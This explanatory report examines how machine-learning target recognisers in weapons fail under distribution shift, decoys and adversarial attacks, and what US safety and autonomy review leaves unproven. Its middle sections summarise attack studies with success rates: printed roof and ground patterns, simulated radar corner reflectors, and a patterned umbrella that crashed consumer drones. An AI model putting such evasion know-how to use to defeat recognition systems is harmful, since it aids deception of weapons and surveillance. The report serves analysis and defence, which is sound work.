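# Spoofing and perception failure in machine-learning targeting: what US safety analysis and autonomy review leave unproven

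## What is machine-learning targeting, and how can its perception fail?

Machine-learning targeting is the use of software trained on example data to find and recognise military targets in the output of cameras, radars and other sensors. The military calls this task automatic target recognition, and the component that does it is the target recogniser. In recent designs this is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. A perception failure occurs when the recogniser's output does not match what is there, whatever the cause. For example, it may identify a bus as a troop carrier or miss a tank entirely. In the United States, a safety standard and a policy directive govern what developers must show about such failures before a weapon enters service.

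### From sensor to engagement

Military writers call the steps that lead to an attack the kill chain. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an essay from July 2026, divides it into identifying, tracking and engaging a target, but describing perception requires finer steps. When a drone films a road, detection marks the parts of the image that may contain a target. Classification sorts each part into a category such as truck or tank, and identification narrows the category to a particular model, or to friend or foe. Tracking follows the same object from frame to frame. Selection is the choice of that object as the one to attack, and engagement is the attack itself.

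Radar systems follow a similar order. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical design to Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre at MIT, which proposed three passes in 1993. The first discards obvious background, the second separates real targets from natural clutter, and the third assigns the category and sometimes the exact type, such as a Boeing 737 rather than an Airbus A330. "Detection" now usually covers the first two passes.

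A learned model can perform any step up to tracking and can contribute to selection. Errors in early steps are hard to correct later. If detection misses a missile launcher, no later step receives it. If classification labels an ambulance as an armoured car, the tracker will still follow the ambulance under the wrong label.

US policy classifies weapons by whether a human or the weapon selects the targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can both choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still acquire, track and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot, and guide the munition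 as it homes in. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, each drone could also identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and could adjust its flight path after losing the radio signal. A weapon with a human operator can therefore still rely on machine target recognition, and the operator may be choosing from a list that the software produced. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and treats the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

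A camera records light as a grid of brightness values, and people can check the picture by eye. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and in nearly all weather. An aircraft sends out radio pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes from the whole flight path as if one very large antenna had received them. In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) simulated the full sequence for an aircraft circling a target. Signal processing turned the echoes into a two-dimensional image, and a neural network classified the image from its brightness values. SAR images look little like photographs. Grainy speckle covers them, and according to Zhou and colleagues, even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly.

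### How a classifier learns, and what its score means

Suppose engineers want a classifier that tells tanks, trucks and buses apart. They collect images, which people label. A neural network passes each image's brightness values through many layers of multiplication and addition and outputs one number per class. Its adjustable values, called weights, start out arbitrary, so its first outputs are useless. A formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the correct label. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to that error, and the training software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many repetitions, the network classifies the training images well, and the engineers test it on labelled images held back from training.

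The result depends heavily on the images. Goodwin and colleagues used simulation, so they could generate as many as they liked. They produced 1,000 radar images of each of 715 objects in four simple shapes. Measured radar images are scarcer. MSTAR, the US vehicle dataset from 1995 that became a standard benchmark, has 14,557 images of ten vehicle types. Recent methods score so high on it that Zhou and colleagues consider it close to saturation, and they warn that its range of scenes and conditions is so limited that it may be a poor guide to real operations.

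The last layer of a classifier usually converts its raw outputs into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Engineers often call these scores probabilities, but a score of 0.94 for "tank" does not necessarily mean a 94 per cent chance that the object is a tank. The usual conversion raises the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each raw output and divides each result by their total. Raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 for tank, truck and bus give "tank" a score of about 0.94. Doubling them to 8, 2 and 0 raises the score to about 0.997 without changing the ranking. A network that doubled all its outputs would therefore choose the same labels and make the same mistakes, but give its top choice a higher score.

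The network may also encounter objects that belong to none of its classes. Its scores must add up to 1 across the classes it has, so it will score a combine harvester as some mixture of tank, truck and bus, possibly with a high score for one of them. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for the NATO-linked Joint Air Power Competence Centre, mentions image classifiers that labeled random noise as objects. A score can serve as a probability if testers check it against outcomes and find, for example, that the network correctly classified about nine in ten of the objects with scores near 0.9. This property, called calibration, is not guaranteed to hold for data unlike the test data.

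### Distribution shift, decoys and adversarial examples

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Snow, dust, a replacement sensor or a steeper viewing angle can cause it without anyone intending it. Radar researchers call conditions that resemble the training data "standard operating conditions" and those that differ from it "extended operating conditions". Zhou and colleagues report that models trained under standard conditions often do worse under extended ones, partly because a network may rely on correlations that hold in a particular dataset but not elsewhere.

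A decoy is an object made to pass for a real target, to people or machines. An inflatable tank is a familiar example. A recogniser that labels it "tank" may be working as its designers intended, because the object has the outline of a tank. A human analyst might well make the same mistake from the same picture. Spoofing is the wider practice of feeding a sensor or model false signals so that it accepts them as real. It does not require a decoy, since a transmitter can send false echoes to a radar.

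An adversarial example is an input or object that someone has deliberately altered so that a learned model misclassifies it. The alteration exploits what the model learned, and a human observer may notice nothing wrong. In one case that Alhajjar cites, small changes to the pixels made a classifier label a school bus an ostrich. Goodwin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the boundary that training draws between classes. Getting the last difficult images right tends to produce a very intricate boundary, so close to those images that a slight change moves them across it. They say a classifier optimised for robustness has a less precise boundary and loses some accuracy on ordinary images, but is probably more reliable in use.

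These failures overlap. Zhou and colleagues count camouflage among the extended operating conditions, although an enemy applies it deliberately, and a decoy could carry a pattern designed to fool a particular network. The distinction still matters for testing. Testers can prepare for distribution shift by collecting data in snow or dust, but with adversarial examples the opponent chooses the conditions, possibly after learning what the testers tried.

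### Average error and worst-case error

Some notation makes the difference exact. Write *x* for an input image, *y* for its correct label and *f(x)* for the class that the recogniser puts out. The error on one image, err, is 1 if the class is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *P* be the distribution from which the training images came, and *Q* the distribution of images in the field. Three quantities follow:

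E(P) = average of err(f(x), y) over images from P

E(Q) = average of err(f(x), y) over images from Q

W(Q) = average, over images from Q, of the largest err(f(x + r), y) that any change r in A can cause

Here *A* is the set of changes that the attacker can make. It comes from a threat model, a written statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Goodwin and colleagues limit the size of the changes, so *A* contains every change *r* whose magnitude is below a small number ε. For someone painting a vehicle, *A* would be the patterns that fit on its surface.

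An ordinary laboratory test estimates E(P). If a recogniser gets 20 of 1,000 held-back images wrong, the estimate is 2 per cent. Distribution shift makes E(Q) differ from E(P), and testing on more images from *P* will not show by how much. Suppose that, for each of 700 of the 980 images the recogniser got right, some change in *A* would make its answer wrong. The same recogniser then has a worst-case error of 72 per cent on the same 1,000 images.

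Testers can estimate an average by sampling, and more images give a tighter estimate, but they have to search for a maximum. Finding a harmful change proves that one exists, but testers may find none simply because they searched badly. Goodwin and colleagues note that a common quick method can miss adversarial examples, and that solving the full search problem is difficult. Without a mathematical proof that covers every change in *A*, a measured worst-case error is only a lower limit on the true one.

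Decoys enter the formulas through *Q*. Each decoy is an object whose correct label is "not a target", and the enemy decides how many to put out. The enemy therefore partly controls error in the field, even without adversarial examples. Alhajjar observes that robotic systems appeal most for enemy-held or contested ground, because it is the most dangerous for soldiers, and that the enemy also has the most control over the environment there.

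### False alarms and misses

The formulas count every mistake as 1, but no commander would weigh all mistakes equally. A false positive is a report of a target where there is none, and a false negative is a real target that the system misses. Alhajjar's examples are a friendly combat vehicle classified as an enemy one and an enemy fighter jet classified as a bird. A false positive may lead to what the Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A false negative lets an attack through, and could easily be the deadlier error for a ship that relies on automatic missile defence. Designers can reduce false positives by raising the score an object needs before the system reports it as a target, but this adds false negatives.

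Because targets are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false reports than true ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the system reports as targets. Suppose a radar image contains 10,000 candidate objects, ten of them real targets, and the recogniser finds all ten with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It will also report about 100 non-targets, so roughly ten in every eleven reports will be wrong.

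### Deception through the sensor

An attacker can cause all this without touching the weapon's computer, because the false input arrives through the lens or antenna. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, Yu and Chopra used a smartphone to photograph 1/35-scale plastic models of a Bradley fighting vehicle and a mortar carrier. Physical changes to the vehicles' appearance degraded a neural network's performance. Because the experiment used toy vehicles at close range, it is better evidence that such attacks are possible than of how dangerous they are on a battlefield.

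Goodwin and colleagues modelled changes to the radar signal reaching the sensor, which they considered more realistic than changes to the pixels of the finished image. They also suggest that in ballistic missile defence, an adversary could, years before any engagement, corrupt the data used to train the defender's model, because the adversary controls what the defender can observe during the adversary's own tests. Alhajjar describes "transferability", the tendency of an input that confuses one model to confuse another, which means an attacker may not need a copy of the software.

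Computer security addresses a different danger. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in national security, defines AI security as protection of the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems". Copying a recogniser's weights breaches confidentiality, and altering them breaches integrity. A truck whose paint fools the recogniser causes a wrong output even though the weights remain secret and unaltered and the system keeps running. One could stretch "integrity" to cover false outputs, and the memorandum does include adversarial attacks among the events that incident response must handle. Even so, showing that nobody has tampered with a computer does not establish that its target recogniser is right.

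### The two US regimes

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, sets out how to search systematically for hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. For software, the standard sets the depth of analysis and testing, called the level of rigor, according to how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has.

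Autonomy review under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 combines policy requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with senior approval of many autonomous ones, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive requires AI in these weapons to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". In June 2026, the White House ordered the "Secretary of War" to update the directive within 90days, using that title because the Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War.

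Both regimes depend on assurance evidence, meaning the tests, analyses and records used to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe or reliable. An assurance gap exists where the rules require a claim but no specific evidence for it. For example, the rules might require a claim that a recogniser resists spoofing without specifying which attacker to assume or how large a worst-case error is acceptable.

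## How well do adversarial examples work against target recognition?

Adversarial examples can make an image recogniser fail almost completely when researchers edit the image file. Printed or built versions in front of a real camera are usually less effective, and their effect varies a lot between vehicles, viewing heights and models.

A digital attack edits the image file, and a physical attack puts a real object in front of a real sensor. In a simulated attack, software computes how an altered object would appear to the sensor. Experiments also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has a full copy of the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker doesn't, and usually develops the attack on a substitute model, hoping it will also fool the original.

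The best-known physical example is a 3D-printed turtle from 2018 that a vision program classified as a rifle. In 2019, another group used printed cardboard patches to hide people from a detector. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* that nearly all such tests took place on the ground at fairly short distances, and they tested the idea on images taken from the air.

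### Printed patterns seen from above

The researchers trained YOLOv3, a popular object detector, to find cars in overhead images. In a white-box attack, with full access to that model, they designed patterns to fool it, printed them, and laid them on the roofs of cars or on the ground around them. They filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. They measured objectness, the detector's score from 0 to 1 for whether a region contains an object. In a side street, the roof patterns cut the average score by 66 to 80 per cent, while the ground patterns cut it by 57 per cent for one car and 25 per cent for another. In a car park, the roof patterns cut the three cars' scores by 25, 49 and 79 per cent.

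Those differences determine whether the attack works. A 79 per cent cut lowers a car's score from 0.9 to about 0.19, so the detector misses it at the 0.5 threshold the researchers used when preparing their data. A 25 per cent cut leaves the score at about 0.68, and the detector still reports the car. The outdoor trial compared patterned cars only with bare ones, so some of the effect may come simply from covering the roof. In the digital version of the car park test, a random roof pattern lowered the score by 51 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the designed one.

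Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured the effect on detection itself, using edited images of the side street. They used mean average precision, which falls when the detector misses cars, reports cars that are not there or marks them in the wrong place. A designed roof pattern lowered it from 56 per cent to 6 per cent, and a random one lowered it to 20 per cent. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the designed patterns, but the random roof pattern caused a drop more than two-thirds as large. Their outdoor figures are those of Du and colleagues, so the two papers contain only one physical trial between them.

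Several groups have covered the whole vehicle with a pattern and tested it on toy cars. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used a driving simulator and 1:24 models, and *CNCA* (2024) used 1:12 models. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) used 1:12 cars photographed from 5 and 10 centimetres away. At full size, those distances would be 60 centimetres and 1.2 metres, much closer than a drone would normally be when it first has to recognise a vehicle.

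Patterns that people could realistically apply also tend to be weaker. According to *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024), unrestricted patterns were highly effective against overhead detectors, while patterns restricted for practicality were less effective. Changing the vehicle's shape as well restored most of the lost effectiveness.

### What gets lost between the file and the object

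In a digital attack, the researcher chooses the exact pixels that reach the model. A printed pattern changes before it reaches the model, because the printer cannot reproduce every colour, sun and shade alter the colours again outdoors, the camera adds noise, and the viewing angle distorts the pattern. When early experimenters printed altered images and photographed them, the attacks weakened, and they weakened further at other angles and distances.

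The effect also depends on placement: ground patterns lowered objectness more than roof patterns did in edited images, but less outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that ground patterns work by changing the car's surroundings, so a small error in placement or a shift in viewpoint spoils them, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car.

Adversarial patterns can be just as sensitive to changes in colour. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a team at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB designed patterns that resemble military splinter camouflage. The patterns lost most of their effect when the team changed the colours but kept the shapes. Dust or faded paint might also weaken them, although the team tested only digital images.

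Bad conditions hurt the detector as well as the attacker, so an enemy who waits for fog may not need a very good adversarial pattern. When Woo and Lee added artificial rain, fog, snow and lighting changes to images without any such pattern, mean average precision fell from 56 to 34 per cent. With adversarial patterns in the same conditions, it was between 6 and 14 per cent.

Distance probably matters most. A pattern can affect the model only if the camera resolves it, and a detector can often recognise a vehicle from fewer pixels than are needed to show a detailed pattern on the roof. At some distances, then, the vehicle is still recognisable but the pattern is a blur.

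### Attacks on an unfamiliar model

An enemy will rarely have a copy of the recogniser, so much depends on transfer, meaning whether patterns designed against one model also work against others. The Fraunhofer team put their patterns on the clothing of computer-generated people. Average precision (here on a scale from 0 to 1) was between 0.59 and 0.70 with ordinary patterns in the same colours, and between 0.26 and 0.29 with the designed ones. The team had designed the patterns against a single model, YOLOv10b. Across four generations of YOLO detectors, the average drop was about 0.37, ranging from 0.18 for the most resistant model to 0.51 for the least. The patterns transferred substantially, but only within one family of detectors, and the team expressly does not claim that they would hide a real person.

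*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports a physical black-box test on three consumer drones that follow a person by camera. The person carried an umbrella with a printed pattern, and each drone made ten flights. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, in 60 per cent of flights and within 6 metres in 30 per cent, but it never crashed. The lighter DJI Neo and HoverAir, which normally follow at about 2 metres, crashed in 60 and 80 per cent of flights respectively.

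These drones follow a person the user has already selected, which is closer to homing on a target than recognising one. The result is still important because the researchers had no access to the drones' software and the attack affected a whole flight, including the drone's own reactions. Digital tests would not have predicted it. The successful pattern had worked only about 18 per cent of the time, on the researchers' measure, against other trackers. The other patterns they printed did not fool the commercial drones.

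It is less clear that the successful pattern worked as an adversarial example, because it looked like a standing person. In digital tests on the tracker it was designed for, it scored 42 per cent, slightly below the 46 per cent for a plain photograph of the person the drone was following. The umbrella may have worked partly as a decoy against the commercial drones.

### Radar images

Most proposed physical attacks on radar use corner reflectors, three-sided metal shapes that reflect a radar pulse back to its source and appear as bright spots. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated four small reflectors on and around the vehicles in the MSTAR radar dataset. They assumed that the attacker does not know which direction the radar will view the vehicle from. Their main target was AConvNet, a neural network for radar images that classified 99.6 per cent of test images correctly.

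The reflectors made AConvNet misclassify 69.1 per cent of the images it had previously classified correctly. Randomly arranged reflectors fooled it only 7.4 per cent of the time, so the attack depends on their arrangement, not only on the bright spots they add. The success rate was 40.7 per cent with three well-placed reflectors and 82.2 per cent with eight. Reflectors positioned to fool AConvNet also fooled another network, AlexNet, 76.9 per cent of the time, although arrangements designed on other networks transferred less well.

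"Fooled" here means that the network assigned the vehicle to another of the dataset's ten types. This did not hide the vehicle, and a commander might well attack a tank labelled as a different armoured vehicle. The results also come from simulation. Lemeire and colleagues write that this is true of every evaluation in the field, and that nobody has validated such an attack against a radar in flight. The more recent *SRAW-Attack* (2026) also alters radar images.

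### RAND's case against the threat

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed sceptical case in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US research organisation RAND. They asked whether an enemy could use adversarial examples to hide a valuable object from US surveillance. In their scenario, AI systems search camera images, radar images and intercepted communications, software combines the results, and people check the detections. The enemy has to alter physical objects or signals, because anyone who could break into the network to edit images could do worse damage there. The study covers only hiding, partly because the sponsor preferred that, and leaves out decoys and other ways of causing false detections.

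They first tested how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny photographs of things such as cars, dogs and ships, and attacked it digitally with five levels of knowledge about the network. Without an attack, the network was right 73 per cent of the time.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
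| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues also ran a field test. They drove a Jeep through high desert, with patterns attached to it and others laid along its route, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Three detectors, each trained on a different dataset, analysed the video. The researchers, acting as attackers, had full knowledge of all three. Digital versions of the attack had reduced detection almost to zero. The printed patterns disrupted the detectors at low altitude, and at about 100 feet (30 metres) two of them reported the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect stopped. Zhang and colleagues do not give detection rates for the physical test. The detectors were also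 poorly suited to the scene. None had a category for Jeeps, two had not been built for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a pattern.

They concluded from this that hiding something from a distant aircraft would take a pattern at least the size of a football field, which rules out hiding moving vehicles this way. They also calculated that if an attack succeeds in 99 per cent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector will still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it.

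For radar, a simulated reflector one foot wide in the centre of each vehicle cut the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, while reflectors scattered at random in the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with the reflectors raised its precision back to 56 per cent. The researchers consider reflectors a poor way to hide, because the bright spots attract attention and may prompt the other side to send a camera.

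The last test used a program that identified speakers from recorded speech with 82 per cent accuracy. A sophisticated adversarial attack lowered its accuracy to 70 per cent, but adding plain static lowered it to 56 per cent, and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 per cent. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies, and that attackers often have cheaper, more effective alternatives.

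### Are they harder to use than ordinary camouflage?

That conclusion is plausible for long-range surveillance, but some of the support for it is weak. Zhang and colleagues cite high knowledge requirements as an obstacle, yet in their test an attacker who knew nothing about the model did almost as much damage as one with full access to it. They suggest that CIFAR-10 may be so uniform that any substitute model ends up much like the original. Substitutes trained on military data may resemble the original less. Even so, the experiment does not show that secrecy would protect a recogniser very well.

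The 100-foot figure is not a general limit either. Du and colleagues measured large effects at 40 and 60 metres, about 130 and 200 feet. Whether a pattern works depends on how many pixels cover it, which varies with the lens and sensor as well as the height, so the football-field estimate is meaningful only for a specified camera. The video calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. But successive frames show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds.

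The comparison with simpler methods relies on the speech test. For camera images, Zhang and colleagues did not test a designed pattern against a camouflage net, paint or a tarpaulin. The closest substitute in these experiments is the random pattern in Woo and Lee's digital test, which supports the sceptics because it produced most of the effect without any knowledge of the model.

Ordinary camouflage also has the advantage that it can deceive people as well as software. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an enemy gains little by fooling only the AI if it has a radar transmitter that can insert false information, because that can fool both. Decoys can also work without knowledge of the model, as their use in war shows. A designed pattern is most useful when people see only what the software selects. In RAND's scenario, people check only the detections, so nobody would review a vehicle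 that the software missed.

Retraining has the same weakness. It worked against the reflectors because the researchers knew what to train on, and Zhang and colleagues concede that attacks which cause misses are hard to notice. They tested recovery only against a reflector in the centre of the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues found that the arrangement of reflectors makes an enormous difference, so an enemy could respond by moving them. Lemeire and colleagues also dispute the point about bright spots, arguing that an attacker has less need to be subtle because people find radar images hard to read.

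Other sceptics think an enemy would rather attack the computer. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), adversarial attacks from the academic literature may fail in real situations, and cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical for someone who already has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks. But keeping a model's weights secret does not stop a pattern that was developed on a substitute model and also works on the original.

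The threat looks most serious for a small, single-camera drone on its final approach. It has no second sensor to correct a mistake, it may have lost its radio link, and it ends its flight at the short distances where printed patterns worked even in RAND's test. RAND's scenario involved searching for targets from afar with several sensors, so its conclusion should not be applied to such a weapon.

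### What open research cannot show

None of these experiments attacked a recogniser that a military has fielded. Armed forces classify those models, the data used to build them and their test results. Zhang and colleagues recommended that the Department of Defense measure attack success on its production models, but outsiders would be unlikely to see the figures.

The published rates therefore cannot serve as failure rates for any weapon. A fielded recogniser might do better than YOLOv3 because it has more training data or additional sensors, or worse because it has to run on a small onboard chip. Published successes may also be unrepresentative, since Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some of the attacks and suspected that their inventors had picked the best examples. A better pattern might also still work at 100 feet, where the tested one stops working.

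## What have decoys and unfamiliar conditions done to targeting in the field?

Outside the laboratory, target recognisers have failed mostly because conditions differed from their training data or because an enemy disguised targets with simple materials such as tyres, paint and nets. No pattern computed to fool a particular model has been publicly confirmed to have defeated a weapon in use. The record is thin, however, and much of it consists of officials' remarks, second-hand figures and claims by the two sides in Ukraine. News reports have connected AI with two deadly strikes, one in Iran and one in Ukraine, but neither is known to have involved a recognition error.

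### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Friendly fire by Patriot, a US system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, is a precedent that did not involve machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers classify the objects its radar tracks and show them to the crew as icons. The system also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF).

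In both cases the radar tracked a real aircraft and the software mislabelled it. The software classified one as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and the other as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. The IFF check that should have caught such errors "performed very poorly" during the war. The Register (2004) reported that the UK Ministry of Defence linked the loss of the Tornado to an IFF failure and to inexperienced US troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

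The crews were a weak check on the software. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust it, which made sense for heavy missile attacks. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had atrophied.

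Patriot was set up for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq its crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, a ratio that the board puts at 4,000 to 1. The 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere. This was distribution shift in a broad sense, because the mix of objects in the sky differed from the one the system was set up for, even though no enemy had deceived it.

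An ordinary held-out test would almost certainly have missed the problem. If the software mislabels one friendly aircraft in a million observations, a test on 1,000 recorded tracks will very probably show no errors. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent trials without an error.

The board writes that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and the board "remains puzzled" why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The automatic protocol also had benefits. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success.

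The board is a good source because it had access to the Army and Air Force investigations. But its full report is classified, and according to the public summary, there is often too little data to establish the exact causes.

### A new viewing angle, and snow

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a similar failure in an experimental machine-learning target recogniser. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, the recogniser first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its reported confidence was 90 per cent.

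Simpson blamed the training data, which makes this a clear case of distribution shift. Images held back from the first sensor would have shown the same oblique view, so an ordinary test on them would have produced a good score. The problem appeared only because someone tested the model on data from a second sensor.

The article calls the change a "subtle tweak", but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and Simpson did not say how much each contributed. He also did not give the number of images or define accuracy. A 2026 Air Force Times report says the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", whereas the original article describes a test. Even so, Simpson, an Air Force general, had little reason to exaggerate the failure of an Air Force program, and his remarks may be the closest public equivalent to an official account of a learned recogniser failing.

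Collecting more varied images is the obvious remedy, but it is harder for weapons than for driverless cars, because engineers cannot photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from any angle and in any weather, as they can pedestrians. Developers therefore increasingly train on artificial images, which may differ from real ones in other ways.

Figures for Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding objects in imagery with AI, suggest that weather can have a comparable effect. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, wrote that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times, citing 2024 Bloomberg reporting, describes the numbers as Pentagon data, but applies them to "objects" rather than tanks and puts Maven's accuracy below 30 per cent in "adverse conditions".

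Neither account gives the soldiers' score in snow. Snow covers vehicles and removes contrast, so people would presumably do worse too, and some of the drop may reflect poor pictures rather than a gap in the training data. Distribution shift is the most likely explanation for the rest, but the published numbers don't show how much each contributed. They also omit false alarms and are at least two years old, so they are weak evidence of how Maven's current models perform.

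A held-out test would have revealed the weakness only if it included snowy images and the testers scored them separately. If a tenth of the images show snow, a recogniser that gets 30 per cent of those right and 63 per cent of the others still averages about 60 per cent. Someone who saw only that average would not know that the system was of little use in a Ukrainian winter.

### Tyres on bombers

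Enemies can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In the autumn of 2023, Russia began laying car tyres on the wings and bodies of bombers at its Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare a camera image with a stored library of targets, though some observers thought the tyres were armour against drones. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which use an infrared camera in the last stage of flight, and had reportedly adapted its own Neptune missile in a similar way.

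Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported that explanation in September 2024, saying that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". This is an informed statement about computer vision in general, but Moore did not name a weapon that had missed because of tyres or give a failure rate. A seeker that matches stored pictures also does not necessarily use machine learning.

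The Moscow Times (2025) reported that footage of Operation Spiderweb shows Ukrainian drones attacking bombers with tyres on their wings. Ukraine's security service says the raid hit 41 aircraft. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), reports suggest that Ukraine had trained the drones' software on old Russian aircraft in museums. Even if those aircraft had no tyres on them, the raid does not show how tyres affect software working alone, because the drones combined AI with manual control, as the Ukrainian news outlet Hromadske explained. A human pilot can easily recognise a bomber under a layer of tyres, so the raid shows only that tyres do not protect an aircraft from a weapon with a person at the controls.

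### Zebra stripes and the retraining cycle

In about June 2026, Russian forces began painting trucks with black-and-white or grey-and-white stripes, as Ukraine stepped up attacks on supply routes with AI-assisted drones. The paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", as Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas put it in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). Humphreys expected any one design to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the paint.

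Moore had made the same point about tyres, that if retraining takes six months and the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day, the defender does a lot of work for little gain. Moore wanted soldiers in the field to be able to label new images and retrain the model themselves.

Nobody has published a measurement of the stripes' effect. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* suggests that they are meant to prevent detection while a drone searches on its own, but notes that a human still supervises many of these drones. The stripes are conspicuous to people, so they could help a human operator find the truck. An expert at RUSI, a British defence think tank, said the effect would depend on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, whether the drone also has a thermal camera, and whether the paint reduces the vehicle's heat signature.

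Tyres and stripes cause distribution shift, but they are also adversarial examples in the broad sense, because the change is deliberate. As far as is known, nobody computed them against a model, as was done for most of the laboratory patterns. The nearest laboratory equivalent is the random roof pattern in Woo and Lee's digital test. An ordinary held-out test would not show how a model handles tyres or stripes, because no images of them existed when developers collected the data.

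Ordinary camouflage may matter more than decoys or unfamiliar conditions. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". This is one manufacturer's estimate, not backed by a test that anyone can check, but he sells drones with this kind of software, so the admission runs against his commercial interest.

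### Decoys aimed at radars, people and software

Decoys have a much better documented effect on air defences than on learned recognisers. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed drones called Gerbera and Parodiya towards Ukraine alongside armed Shaheds. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a strong radar reflector that makes their signature close enough to a Shahed's for defenders to treat them as a threat. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys made up half of some swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine responded with cheaper interceptors, including the $2,500 Sting drone, which can cost less than its target.

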